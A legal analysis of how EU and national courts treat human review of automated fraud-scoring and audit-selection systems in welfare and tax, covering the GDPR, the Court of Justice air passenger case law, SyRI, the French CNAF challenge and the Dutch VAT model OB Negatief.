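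The best argument for human review after a decision, rather than before it, starts with the workload. Suppose an office adjusts 400,000 benefits every January because the statutory rates have changed. Reviewing each for five minutes would take about 33,000 working hours, or around 20 officials for a year, only to check arithmetic. The officials would probably stop paying attention within days, and the payments would be late. Review after an objection puts the same hours into cases where someone has reported a problem. The reviewer also has the claimant's explanation, which the software lacked.

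Dutch administrative law offers a workable way to decide which decisions need an official. An authority must normally let people respond before it takes certain adverse decisions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that these decisions cannot be fully automated, because the person's response is not known in advance. The authority may skip this step for decisions that set a financial claim or obligation, but only if an objection can fully undo the harm. The regulator concludes that the software must detect cases where an objection may not do so. An unexpectedly large demand, due at short notice from someone with little money, should go to an official who hears the person first, as should a decision that may trigger measures by other authorities that are hard to reverse.

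This test gives a court a definite way to decide whether the safeguards are "suitable". Later review can be enough for a routine adjustment or a small tax correction. It is a much less convincing safeguard for stopping someone's only income, or for a finding of fraud, which requires judging what the person knew and intended.

Whether a decision takes effect while an objection is pending matters as much as who reviews it. If an authority announces that it will stop a benefit in six weeks and keeps paying until an official has dealt with any objection, the claimant gets most of the protection of prior review. In German tax law, by contrast, an objection does not normally suspend the duty to pay, so a taxpayer with a wrong assessment may have to apply separately for a suspension. A lawyer should therefore check the rules on suspension before accepting a right to object as an adequate safeguard.

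### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22 to list the conditions under which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing", instead of stating a right not to be subject to such a decision. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision.

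The change would matter less to benefit claimants and taxpayers than to bank customers, because authorities seldom rely on contracts and would still need a law with suitable safeguards. The new text would also permit automated decisions "only where" one of the conditions applies, so all others would remain prohibited. The risk is that courts, which tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly, might read a list of permitted cases more generously.

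The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 11 February 2026. They opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, White reports. Under that plan, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the individual. The change could indirectly affect automated decisions, because Article 22 protects people only where the GDPR applies. A contractor that scores claimants' files without names might argue that it handles no personal data. The GDPR would still cover the benefits office that matches the scores to claimants, but claimants could find it harder to get information from the contractor.

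The member states' governments have moved back towards the existing text. A May 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) again describes Article 22 as a right, but keeps the clarification about contracts. The June draft of the Council's negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), restores the words "right not to be subject" in the article itself. In October, the governments agreed their final position, which also keeps the existing definition of personal data.

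Parliament has been slower. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that divisions within the EPP, the largest group, led Parliament to pause its negotiations. Parliament still had no position in late October, so the agreement that EU leaders wanted by the end of 2026 now looks very difficult to reach.

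As of December 2026, the institutions have not adopted the proposal. Even if they do, it will probably not help an authority defend decisions it has already taken, because courts usually review a benefit or tax decision under the law in force when it was made.

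## What the Court of Justice requires of human checks on automated matches

The Court of Justice has set its most specific requirements for human checks in cases about borders and national security, where software compares people's data with a database or a set of criteria and reports a match. In 2006 it held that officials could not act on a match alone, and by 2022 it was prescribing how they must check a match. None of these cases concerned benefits or tax, so a claimant who cites them must explain why they apply to her case.

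### Refusing entry because of a database alert

In February 1999 Mr Farid, an Algerian who lived in Dublin with his Spanish wife, flew from Algeria to Barcelona, where officials refused him entry. Germany had entered an alert against him in the Schengen Information System, a database that European border and police authorities share. The alert gave no reason. Spain later refused him a visa because of it, and refused two visa applications from Mr Bouchair, another Algerian with a Spanish wife, because of a similar alert.

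The European Commission took Spain to court in *Commission v Spain* (C-503/03). Spain argued that only Germany could assess or correct the alerts, and that the shared rules obliged every other state to refuse entry, according to the judgment reproduced in Statewatch's *European Court of Justice rule against Spain on refusal of entry* (2006).

The Court accepted that an alert was evidence for refusing entry, but held that officials needed further information to corroborate it. EU free-movement law allowed Spain to exclude an EU citizen's husband on public policy grounds only if he posed a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, and officials had to establish this before refusing him entry. Germany, however, could have entered the alert because of an old conviction or a breach of immigration rules, without assessing whether he was dangerous now.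 Spain could have asked Germany about the alert, since the participating states ran a network of offices that had to answer such questions within 12 hours.

Advocate General Kokott had warned the Court that adopting alerts automatically would delegate the decision to the authority that issued them. She added that acting on an unlawful alert would lead to further breaches, as *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* recounts.

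When benefits offices match data, an official can similarly treat a shared address as evidence of a shared household, but still has to find out how the people there live. *Commission v Spain* supports that argument only by analogy, because free-movement law expressly required a decision based on personal conduct.

### Checking a match before any adverse measure

In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), decided in October 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed a French law that let the state order telecoms providers to screen all their users' traffic and location data for signs of a terrorist threat. The Court called this a particularly serious interference with fundamental rights because the screening covered people with no link to terrorism and the data could reveal what they looked at online. It allowed a state to use such screening only while it faced a serious threat to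 national security, and only for a strictly limited period.

The Court of Justice of the European Union required authorities to re-examine every positive result individually "by non-automated means" before taking any measure against the person. The Court reasoned that automated analysis always involves some margin of error, so a measure could not rest "solely and decisively" on the automated result. The authorities also had to check regularly that their criteria and databases were reliable and up to date.

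The Court's example of an adverse measure was collecting the flagged person's traffic and location data in real time, which is a step in an investigation rather than a final decision. If the same rule applied to benefits, an official would have to examine a flag before the authority put a claimant under observation, and arguably before it sent inspectors to her home. The example gives little support for requiring that check before the authority asks for a tenancy agreement, which is a much milder step.

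### The air passenger judgment

The most detailed requirements come from *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), in which a Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law implementing a 2016 directive on airline passenger data. Under the directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with preset criteria to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff review each match before passing it to the police or another competent authority.

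European Commission figures showed that at least five out of six passengers the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be wrong matches. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) did not think this made the system useless, because it had also identified passengers who did present a risk. But the Court held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. Without that check, most of the people referred to the police would have been wrong matches, and the state could hardly have justified screening every passenger.

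The reviewers rejected many matches, and these error figures come only from those rejections. If the reviewers had approved every match, the recorded error rate would have been zero. A low false positive rate reported by a benefits office is therefore weak evidence that its flags are accurate, unless someone other than its reviewers has tested them.

The Court upheld the directive, but only by reading its requirements strictly. Staff must examine every match individually for false positives and discriminatory results. They may pass a match on only if their review gives them grounds for reasonable suspicion, not merely because they could not rule out wrongdoing.

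Member states must also give reviewers clear and precise rules. The unit needs objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in a relevant offence and whether the processing was free of discrimination, partly so that different reviewers treat similar cases alike. A benefits manual that tells officials to "assess each flag carefully" would fall short of this, but explaining which evidence distinguishes a lodger from a partner might be enough.

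The unit must keep records of all the processing, including the human review, so that others can verify whether it was lawful. This duty covers matches that staff confirm as well as those they reject, so recording reasons only for rejections would not be enough.

When the police decide what to do, they must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the automated result. In a benefits office, the same rule would stop an official from acting on a high score that a colleague had examined and found to be wrong.

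The Court also excluded self-learning systems, meaning those that can change their own criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It relied on the directive's word "pre-determined" and also pointed out that nobody might be able to understand why such a program had reported a match. The reviewer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger might be unable to challenge the result in court. As under the French rule, a model that stays unchanged after training is probably not excluded, though it can be just as opaque.

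A court that reviews the resulting decision must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The person concerned must be able to do the same, except where state security is at risk. During the earlier administrative procedure, the authorities may keep the criteria secret, but the person must be able to understand enough about how they work to decide whether to sue. Article 15 of the GDPR separately gives the person a right to some of the same information.

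Some of the Court's other conditions affect the quality of the review. The selection criteria must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. The unit must revise the criteria regularly in light of experience, partly to reduce false positives, and must have enough staff and equipment to carry out the reviews.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly good system can have an error rate of five in six when few people have done anything wrong. Suppose a benefits authority scores 1,000,000 recipients, of whom 1 per cent, or 10,000, are fraudulent. Its model detects 80 per cent of those committing fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest recipients.

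The model correctly flags 8,000 people and misses 2,000. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 honest recipients, or 5 per cent. So 86 per cent of the 57,500 flags are wrong. The authority could still truthfully say that its model classifies about 95 per cent of recipients correctly.

What happens next depends on the officials. The following figures assume that they keep every correct flag:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
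|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 8,000 | 49,500 | 86% |
| Officials clear 90% of the false flags | 8,000 | 4,950 | 38% |
| Officials clear 20% of the false flags | 8,000 | 39,600 | 83% |

Careful review clears 44,550 honest people, but more than a third of those still under suspicion have done nothing wrong. Weak review barely changes the proportion of honest people among those under suspicion.

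An override rate alone does not show whether officials exercise independent judgment. In the example, 86 per cent of the flags are wrong, so officials who judged every case correctly would override 86 per cent of them. In the weak review they override only 17 per cent, though an authority might present that rate as proof of independent judgment. A high rate is not proof either, because officials could clear 90 per cent of all flags at random. That would leave 800 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so 86 per cent of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

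The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10 per cent of recipients were committing fraud, the same model would produce 80,000 correct flags and 45,000 false ones, so only 36 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A lawyer should therefore ask what share of flags turned out to be wrong, because a general accuracy figure does not show this.

Human checks also depend on staffing. At half an hour per file, checking 57,500 flags would take 28,750 hours, or about a year's work for 17 officials. If the authority assigned three officials for that year, they would have roughly five minutes per file.

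### Whether the standard applies to benefits and tax

The Court justified human review by the margin of error in automated analysis, a reason that isn't specific to terrorism. A benefits office that scores all its recipients also screens people who are not under suspicion, often using unverified data. If most of its flags are wrong, its officials' checks matter as much as those of the air passenger units. The consequences can also be worse, because a claimant may lose her income, whereas passengers cleared by a reviewer may never know they were flagged.

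The Court has applied reasoning from one field in another, basing the passenger's right to understand the criteria partly on an earlier visa case. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* discusses the three border and security judgments together with SCHUFA, as responses to a common concern about automated and semi-automated decisions.

Applying the standard to tax would also cover cases that Article 22 can miss. A University of Antwerp commentary argues that Article 22 suits tax administration badly because several people may plan and prioritise audits after an algorithm has selected the taxpayers. Their involvement can take the case outside Article 22 even if the algorithm mattered most. The air passenger judgment requires someone to check the match itself, however many people handle the case later.

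An authority has a good counterargument based on the legislation. The air passenger directive expressly requires individual review and records, and the Court was interpreting those provisions. The GDPR does not list equivalent requirements, and Article 22(2)(b) allows a law to authorise decisions that no official has checked in advance. That exception would have little use if the Charter always required a prior check. In SCHUFA, a year after the air passenger judgment, the Court listed the safeguards that such laws must include, and the only human check among them was the person's right to obtain human intervention.

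The authority can also argue that its screening is less intrusive than the screening of air passengers. People who apply for a benefit expect the office to check their income, whereas passengers who book a flight haven't asked the state for anything. The air passenger system also let states keep booking data for five years. But a welfare file may reveal a person's health, debts and relationships, often more than an airline knows, so a court should look at the data actually used.

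The difference in aims creates difficulties for both the authority and the claimant. The Court held that fighting serious crime can justify a serious interference with privacy, but that fighting ordinary crime cannot. The directive's list of offences includes fraud, but only where the maximum sentence is at least three years, and member states must still exclude ordinary crime. An authority that stresses how modest its aim is may therefore weaken its own case. But if a claimant persuades the court that benefit screening interferes with privacy as seriously as air passenger screening, the authority may be unable to screen for minor fraud at all, even with excellent human review. Judges may be reluctant to go that far. The authority would probably reply that paying benefits correctly is a legitimate aim separate from fighting crime.

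A court does not have to accept or reject the standard as a whole, because its parts have different legal foundations:

| Requirement | Why the Court imposed it | Case for applying it to benefits and tax |
|---|---|---|
| Individual review of every match | The directive's wording and the high error rate | Strong if many flags are wrong and the consequences are serious, weak for routine corrections |
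| Clear criteria for reviewers | The directive, read with the Charter | Fairly strong, because officials need to know what to check |
| Records of the review | The directive's wording | Strong, because the GDPR already requires authorities to demonstrate compliance |
| Priority of the human result | The directive's wording | Fairly strong, because a check that others may ignore protects nobody |
| No self-learning systems | The word "pre-determined" and the right to a remedy | Weak as a general ban, stronger against a model whose results nobody can explain |
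| Court's access to criteria and programs | The right to an effective remedy | Strong wherever EU law applies |

### A Slovak court applies part of the case law to tax

The Slovak Constitutional Court has used the Court's air passenger case law in a tax case. Under a Slovak law, businesses must send every till receipt to a central database in real time. The tax authority combined these data with others to rate businesses by risk, and officials used the ratings to decide whom to check. A group of members of parliament challenged the law. The Constitutional Court gave its judgment, known as *eKasa*, in December 2021, before the Court of Justice decided *Ligue des droits humains*, so it drew on that court's earlier opinion on a planned agreement to share air passenger data with Canada.

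The Slovak judges concluded from that opinion that automated assessment is itself an interference, even if nothing happens to the person afterwards. Husovec explains in *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* that parliament therefore had to authorise the risk scoring expressly, and a management decision by the tax authority was not enough. The judges also expected that officials would often fail to examine the system's results critically. They required that staff demonstrably know the system's weaknesses, and that the authority document and log how it uses the system.

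They did not require an official to review every flag. The legislature could choose how people could challenge errors, for instance through an appeal, a right to correct the data or an individual assessment, as long as the remedy was effective and accessible. Leaving this choice to the legislature may offer limited protection in practice, since Jancat describes the Slovak legislature as passive on automated decision-making in administrative procedure.

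Both sides can also cite the judgment on intrusiveness. The Slovak Constitutional Court (2021) reasoned that businesses must tolerate more scrutiny than private individuals, and that sales data without customers' identities reveal less than telecoms data. It still found the interference serious, because the state was collecting data on the whole market. A benefit claimant can argue that she is owed more protection than a shopkeeper, because she is not running a business and her file concerns her private life. However, a court outside Slovakia may be cautious about relying on the judgment, because it rests on the Slovak constitution.

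Dutch case law does not settle the question. In its 2020 SyRI judgment, the District Court of The Hague relied on Article 8 of the European Convention. VATupdate's *Court upholds VAT assessments and lawfulness of risk selection model* (2026) reports that in 2026 the same court upheld a model that selects VAT returns for audit, finding its legal basis and human oversight sufficient. That summary does not mention the air passenger case law, so an authority should not cite the ruling as a refusal to apply that case law. According to VATupdate, the tax authority argued that the software uses only regular business data and selects cases for further human review. Both points would help the tax authority distinguish the air passenger judgment, though the second depends on what the reviewers do.

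A benefit claimant can use the standard without asking a court to adopt all of it. An authorising law must contain "suitable" safeguards, and she can argue that a right to object afterwards is not suitable if the authority knows that most of its flags are wrong. She needs the system's error rate to make that argument. If the authority has never measured the rate, she can point out that it cannot know whether its officials' checks work.

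## Reviewing a welfare fraud detection system as a whole

A claimant who appeals usually challenges only the decision in her own case. Associations and trade unions sometimes ask the court to rule on the fraud detection system itself or on the law that permits it. They do not need to show that anyone wrongly lost a benefit. The court examines how the system affects everyone whose data it uses, and treats review by officials as one safeguard among several.

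The best-known judgment of this kind is The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (5 February 2020, ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:865). A similar case is pending before France's highest administrative court. In Sweden, a regulator examined a fraud model and closed the case without a ruling.

### How SyRI produced a risk report

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system) let Dutch authorities combine their files to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. Two or more authorities, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would fall outside these categories.

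A foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau (Information Bureau) carried out the first phase. It replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, linked the files, and ran software that compared them with a risk model. According to the State, each indicator in the model was worth points, with less probable indicators worth more, and only a total above a fixed threshold counted as a potential hit. One example in the parliamentary papers was a couple who registered at different addresses but lived together. The bureau then restored the identities behind the potential hits and sent those people's data to the ministry.

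In the second phase, analysts at the ministry's inspectorate assessed who was worth investigating and looked for false positives. The Minister issued a risk report on each person they selected. The participating authorities could use the report to start an investigation, but not as the only ground for a sanction. The design therefore involved people both before the risk report and before any sanction.

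Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021) that the government kept three parts of this process secret: the risk model, the algorithm that made the comparison, and the method the analysts used for the human check afterwards.

### Why the human check did not save the law

The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. If the comparison showed a discrepancy, an authority had to examine it before making any decision with legal consequences. The claimants replied that the risk report was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In their view, removing false positives was not meaningful human intervention, and what an authority did after receiving the report came too late to count.

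The court held that a risk report has no legal effect but does have a "similarly significant effect" on the person's private life. It did not decide whether SyRI met the rest of the definition of an automated decision, or whether an exception applied, because it did not need either answer to apply Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the court's finding on effects as a finding about Article 22, whereas Pels Rijcken thought this was unclear. The wording supports the first reading, because the court used a phrase from the article and relied on the regulators' guidelines about it. But the court used the finding only to assess how far SyRI intruded on private life. The judgment is therefore not authority on how much human involvement takes a risk report outside Article 22.

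Under Article 8 of the Convention, the court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, that the authorities should use new technology for it, and that the State did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. But the law failed the proportionality test, in which the court weighed that aim against the intrusion into private life.

Secrecy was the main weakness in the State's case. The State had refused to disclose the model and its indicators, even to the court, because people might adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not verify that SyRI was a simple decision tree or that its indicators had been properly validated. They also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, particularly as the law did not require anyone to tell them it existed. They saw a further risk that SyRI would treat low social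 status or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The authorities had used it only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas.

The analysts' check was supposed to reduce that risk, but the court held that it was not enough. The public did not know how the analysts made the final selection, the people concerned did not learn the result, and the data protection authority supervised only in general terms and afterwards. The analysts may have done excellent work, but the State had given the court no way to verify this, so the court could give that work little weight.

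The other safeguards were weak too. Each authority judged for itself whether a project needed its data, and no independent body assessed the combined files beforehand. The steering group that advised the Minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The State had assessed the privacy risks of the legislation as a whole before the GDPR applied, but it had not assessed the risks of each project. The court noted that there had been only five projects since the law took effect, so assessing each one would not have been much of a burden.

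The case note *SyRI-wetgeving in strijd met artikel 8 EVRM* (Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak, 2020) points out an apparent contradiction. The court announced it would review the law fully, but later said it had to show restraint. A higher court might have cleared this up, but the State did not appeal.

### What the court did not hold

In the SyRI judgment, the court said that using risk profiles for inspections does not in itself violate Article 8. It also distinguished earlier judgments in which the Centrale Raad van Beroep had accepted data matching to choose cases for inspection. Those cases involved limited data and profiles with an objective justification, while SyRI drew on many sources and its criteria were secret.

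The court found a risk of discrimination that outsiders could not check, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also left open whether SyRI breached any specific provision of the GDPR, and it did not order the State to disclose the risk models or destroy the data. It declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding towards the successful claimants and the people they represented, but left in force the more general provision that lets authorities share data.

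Bastiaans and colleagues call the case a test of the law in the abstract, not of one application of it. An authority with a narrower system can therefore distinguish its case from SyRI fairly easily, especially if it publishes its indicators and tells people when it has flagged them. The judgment can still help claimants on evidence, because an authority that offers its officials' review as a safeguard should expect to explain how that review works.

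### The challenge to the French family benefits algorithm

France's national family benefits fund (CNAF) pays family benefits, housing aid and minimum income support through local offices. Every month it calculates more than 13 million risk scores from the data of over 32 million people, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net. This digital rights association leads the coalition that wants the scoring banned.

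Fifteen organisations asked the fund to withdraw the system. The fund's director did not answer, which French law treats as a refusal. On 15 October 2024 the organisations asked the Council of State to annul that refusal (case 498440), according to a brief published by ANAS, an association of social workers and one of the claimants. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026.

The score estimates the risk of overpayment, not fraud. CNAF (2025) tested a new model and reported that it did better than the 2018 version on both the share of checked files with overpayments of at least €600 over six months and the average size of the overpayments. Many of these overpayments are presumably honest mistakes.

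Staff receive lists of the highest-scoring files, in order of score, but do not see the scores themselves. The claimants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026), cites minutes of the fund's own AI ethics committee in *Mémoire en observations*. According to the minutes, staff check nearly all the files in the top 1 per cent and far fewer of those lower down. In 2021 high scores led to 254,158 checks, which the claimants put at about 1.9 per cent of households. An inspector may well exercise judgment during a check, but at the top of the list the ranking in effect determines who is checked.

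The claimants argue that the score is therefore a decision under Article 22. According to them, CNAF replies that only a formal administrative act can be a decision, and that scoring does not significantly affect anyone. CNAF's first argument looks weak after the Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in SCHUFA.

The second argument is better. The claimants answer that the system exists to steer checks, so if the score had no significant effect on them, the fund would have no reason to process all this data. But a score can determine exactly who gets checked and still leave most of those people with nothing worse than a form to fill in. The claimants also need to show how a check affects a family. A home visit would help their case, because the Dutch regulator considers an unannounced visit too drastic to count as a regular check.

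Their case on discrimination depends less on Article 22. A 2024 internal CNAF study compared the 5 per cent of recipients with the highest scores to all recipients. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, people receiving minimum income support, housing aid or the allowance for disabled children were among those over-represented in that group under both the old and new models. In October 2025, France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, sent the court an opinion that La Quadrature du Net describes as confirming serious discrimination.

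CNAF calls its own study unreliable. It also accepts that its targeting tends "by construction" to select low-income households more often than richer ones, although it selects households with no income less often. It says that selecting files at random or by the size of the payment would only shift checks onto other groups. This may be a good justification if poorer households are overpaid more often because their benefits change with every payslip, but it needs supporting figures, preferably from files that staff checked at random.

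The fund's other defence is that it needs facts about the household to calculate benefits anyway. The claimants have the better argument here, because using a child's disability to raise a suspicion score might treat people worse, even though using it to calculate an allowance does not.

The system has also changed during the litigation. On 15 January 2026 the fund published the code of a new model, which it had started using that month. The claimants are challenging a refusal from 2024, when the fund was using the 2018 model, and in February they were still waiting for that model's code. They have therefore asked the Council of State, as French procedure allows, to end the scoring because of how it works now if the court does not annul the refusal.

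They also want the Council of State to refer the case to the Court of Justice. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no judgment had appeared by early December. The briefs contain useful arguments, but none of these is yet a precedent.

On 12 November La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate case about checks that local benefits offices carry out at the police's request. It says there are several thousand of these checks a year and that a police officer's suspicion is enough to trigger one, with no justification required. If that is right, police officers are selecting some families for reasons even harder to examine than a score. Human selection provides little protection if the person making it never has to explain the choice.

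### The Swedish model that no court reviewed

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, began using a machine-learning model in 2013 to score claims for temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The agency investigated claims that scored high enough. In 2018, the state inspectorate for social insurance concluded that the model, as then designed, did not ensure equal treatment. The agency disputed the analysis and kept the model.

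In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation based on data about people the agency had checked in 2017. The agency had chosen some of them with the model and others at random, so the journalists could compare the two groups. They found that the model disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

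The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, and the agency under inspection stopped using the model before it finished. IMY closed the case on 18 November 2025 because any risks had ended when the system was no longer used. It reported that the agency had no current plans to bring back the same risk profile.

IMY did not decide whether the model was lawful or whether officials' review was adequate, and no court has ruled on either question. The practice changed, but the people the model flagged over more than a decade have no finding they could use in their own claims. Authorities also should not cite IMY's closure of the case as approval.

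### What each kind of case can show about oversight

When one person appeals, the court may conclude from the file that the official rubber-stamped the result, even if the system has good instructions and trained staff. But one official's carelessness is weak evidence of how colleagues work, and the authority can call it an isolated mistake.

A system-wide case can show whether oversight has a fair chance of working. The court can look at what the law requires officials to check, what they see on screen, how many files they handle, and how often they clear people with high scores. The Court of Justice used such figures in the air passenger case. A system can fail in court even without them if the authority keeps the review secret, as SyRI shows. A system-wide case seldom reveals what happened to a particular claimant, and a ruling that a fraud system was unlawful does not prove that she was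 entitled to the money.

Evidence from each kind of case can still be used in the other. A French mother whose file was near the top of the list could use the ethics committee's minutes to argue that nobody really chose to check her. A court reviewing the whole system would learn more about daily practice from 50 appeals in which the same unit gave the same reason than from the unit's manual.

People often cannot bring an individual appeal because they do not know that software selected them. Two writers joined the SyRI case as individuals, but the court declared their claims inadmissible because they could not show a concrete link between their lives and the data in the system. Such a link would have been hard to show, since the law did not require anyone to tell them that the system had used their data. The associations in the case could proceed without this proof.

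System-wide cases have their own weakness, because the authority can change the system before the judgment. Försäkringskassan withdrew its model, and the inspection ended. CNAF replaced its model, and the claimants had to adjust their case. Changing the software is less likely to disrupt an appeal against a past decision, because that decision stays in the file.

### How correct decisions can add up to discrimination

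Individual appeals are worst at revealing biased selection. Suppose a benefits authority pays 10,000 people in group A and 10,000 in group B, and has overpaid 1,000 people in each group. The model selects 2,000 people from group A and 500 from group B, and is no better than chance within each group. The officials who check these files never make a mistake.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
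| Overpaid | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected for a check | 2,000 | 500 |
| Rightly told to repay | 200 | 50 |
| Checked although nothing was wrong | 1,800 | 450 |
| Overpaid but never checked | 800 | 950 |

The two groups were overpaid equally often, yet four times as many people in group A have to repay, and four times as many are checked and found not to have been overpaid. A court that read all 2,500 files would find no error in any of them. The usual performance figures also show no problem, because officials find an overpayment in 10 per cent of the checks in both groups.

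Hardly anyone in group A has a promising appeal. The 200 people who must repay owe the money. The other 1,800 spent weeks collecting bank statements but received no adverse decision they could challenge.

The bias can also reinforce itself. Suppose the authority trains its next model on these results and treats everyone it did not check as correctly paid. Group A then appears to have an overpayment rate of 2 per cent and group B one of 0.5 per cent. The new model therefore rates group A as four times as risky and selects it for checks again, even though the officials' work was accurate.

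An authority may answer that people in group A really were overpaid more often. If so, checking more of them could be lawful. EU equality law allows an apparently neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Using ethnic origin itself as a criterion is much harder to defend, as was using nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. EU equality directives do not protect low income as such, so claimants have to rely on national law, as they partly do in France, or show that the burden falls mainly on a protected group such as women.

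The authority cannot prove a real difference between the groups from the files its model selected, because that selection determined whom officials checked. It has to check some people at random and compare the results. In the example, 1,000 random checks in each group would turn up about 100 overpayments per group, and group A would show no extra risk. A claimant association should ask for those figures early. If the authority has never made random checks, it will have difficulty justifying why it selects one group more often than another.

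## Reviewing how tax authorities select returns for audit

Taxpayers usually challenge audit selection in an appeal against their own tax bill. They argue that the software's selection of their return was unlawful, so the court should disregard whatever the inspector found afterwards. This argument is hard to win, partly because an inspector may do weeks of work between the software flagging the return and the authority issuing the bill, and partly because the taxpayer may owe the money.

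In 2026 the District Court of The Hague upheld an audit that began with the Dutch VAT model OB Negatief, while the data protection regulator doubted that the tax administration could show its selection tools were lawful.

### What OB Negatief selects

The Dutch tax administration uses a model called OB Negatief to sort negative VAT returns from small and medium-sized businesses into those refunded automatically and those an official looks at first. "OB" stands for *omzetbelasting*, the Dutch name for VAT. A business files a negative return to claim a refund when it has paid more VAT to its suppliers than it charged its customers. The tax administration receives about 2.6 million negative returns a year, according to *Signal model office test OB (OBN)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

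The model has two parts: a statistical model that staff trained on past data, and a set of fixed rules that experts wrote from the legislation and known risks. The statistical part gives every return a score that combines the estimated probability of an error with the size of the possible correction, and high-scoring returns go to an official. The data come from the returns, payment records, company details and earlier manual VAT checks. The model does not change itself while in use, but staff retrain it when they think it needs updating.

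Because the score includes the amount of money, a return can score high even if it is probably correct, and an official who treated the score as a measure of suspicion would misread it. If the model simply multiplies the probability of an error by its amount, a return with a 5 per cent chance of a €60,000 error scores 3,000, while one with a 60 per cent chance of a €2,000 error scores 1,200. The first goes to an official ahead of the second, although it is far less likely to contain an error.

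The official then asks for supporting documents, such as invoices, and corrects the return if it is wrong. The tax administration says in the register that it corrects returns only after this manual assessment, and that a "competent and knowledgeable employee" plays a substantial part in the decision. It also says that the model finds more incorrect returns and selects fewer correct ones than manual selection did, but it gives no figures. It left the impact assessment field blank. The entry describes only how the process is supposed to work.

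Businesses whose returns the model passes get their refunds without any human involvement and have no reason to complain, but those whose returns it selects have to wait. A new bakery that has spent €200,000 on ovens, plus 21 per cent VAT, is waiting for €42,000, and a two-month delay could leave the owner unable to pay her staff. She may have a better argument under Article 22 than a company that receives a demand after a long audit, because her wait begins as soon as the model flags the return. But like an applicant waiting for a benefit, she would have to show how long the delay was and what harm it did.

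### What the court in The Hague decided

The tax administration audited X BV, a private limited company, and issued additional VAT assessments for 2018 to 2022, with penalties and interest. The company appealed, and the court dismissed the appeal in full.

The company objected to more than the algorithm. What appears to be a summary of the same judgment on VATupdate lists complaints about the selection, privacy law, a lack of transparency, the inspectors' entry during a home visit, and an investigation that continued after a dissolution. The court rejected all of them. It found that the model had a sufficient legal basis and enough human oversight. It also found no proof of discrimination, according to Drimble's *Algoritmische selectie door de fiscus door de rechterlijke toets* (2026).

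The facts of the audit supported the tax administration's argument that the model only pre-selects returns for human review. OB Negatief scores a single return, whereas the inspector had recalculated the company's turnover over five years. According to VATupdate, the court relied on the audit files and found that they supported the inspector's corrections well enough. A score could not have produced those corrections, so the assessments were hardly "based solely on automated processing", however the company came to the inspector's attention.

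The published summaries give the court's conclusion that human oversight was sufficient, but not what the first official saw on screen when a return was flagged, how long the review took, or how often officials clear the returns that the model selects. A tax authority can cite the judgment to argue that automated selection followed by a full audit can be lawful, but the judgment is weak support for a quick desk check in which the official sees little besides the score.

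The case is also a poor test of Article 22 because the claimant was a limited company. The GDPR protects people and, under its preamble, does not cover the data of companies as such. The court evidently considered the GDPR arguments anyway, but a sole trader, whose VAT return describes her own income and work, would start from a stronger position.

To impose the penalties, the inspector had to prove gross negligence separately, and the court held that he had. A risk score could not have helped him prove it, because the probability that a return is wrong is not evidence of how careless the person who filed it was.

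Another VATupdate summary describes a case in which an administrative office, probably a bookkeeping firm, lost on much the same points. The summary does not name the court and may describe the same judgment, so lawyers would need to check before citing two rulings that uphold OB Negatief. Either way, a district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and an appeal court could assess the oversight differently.

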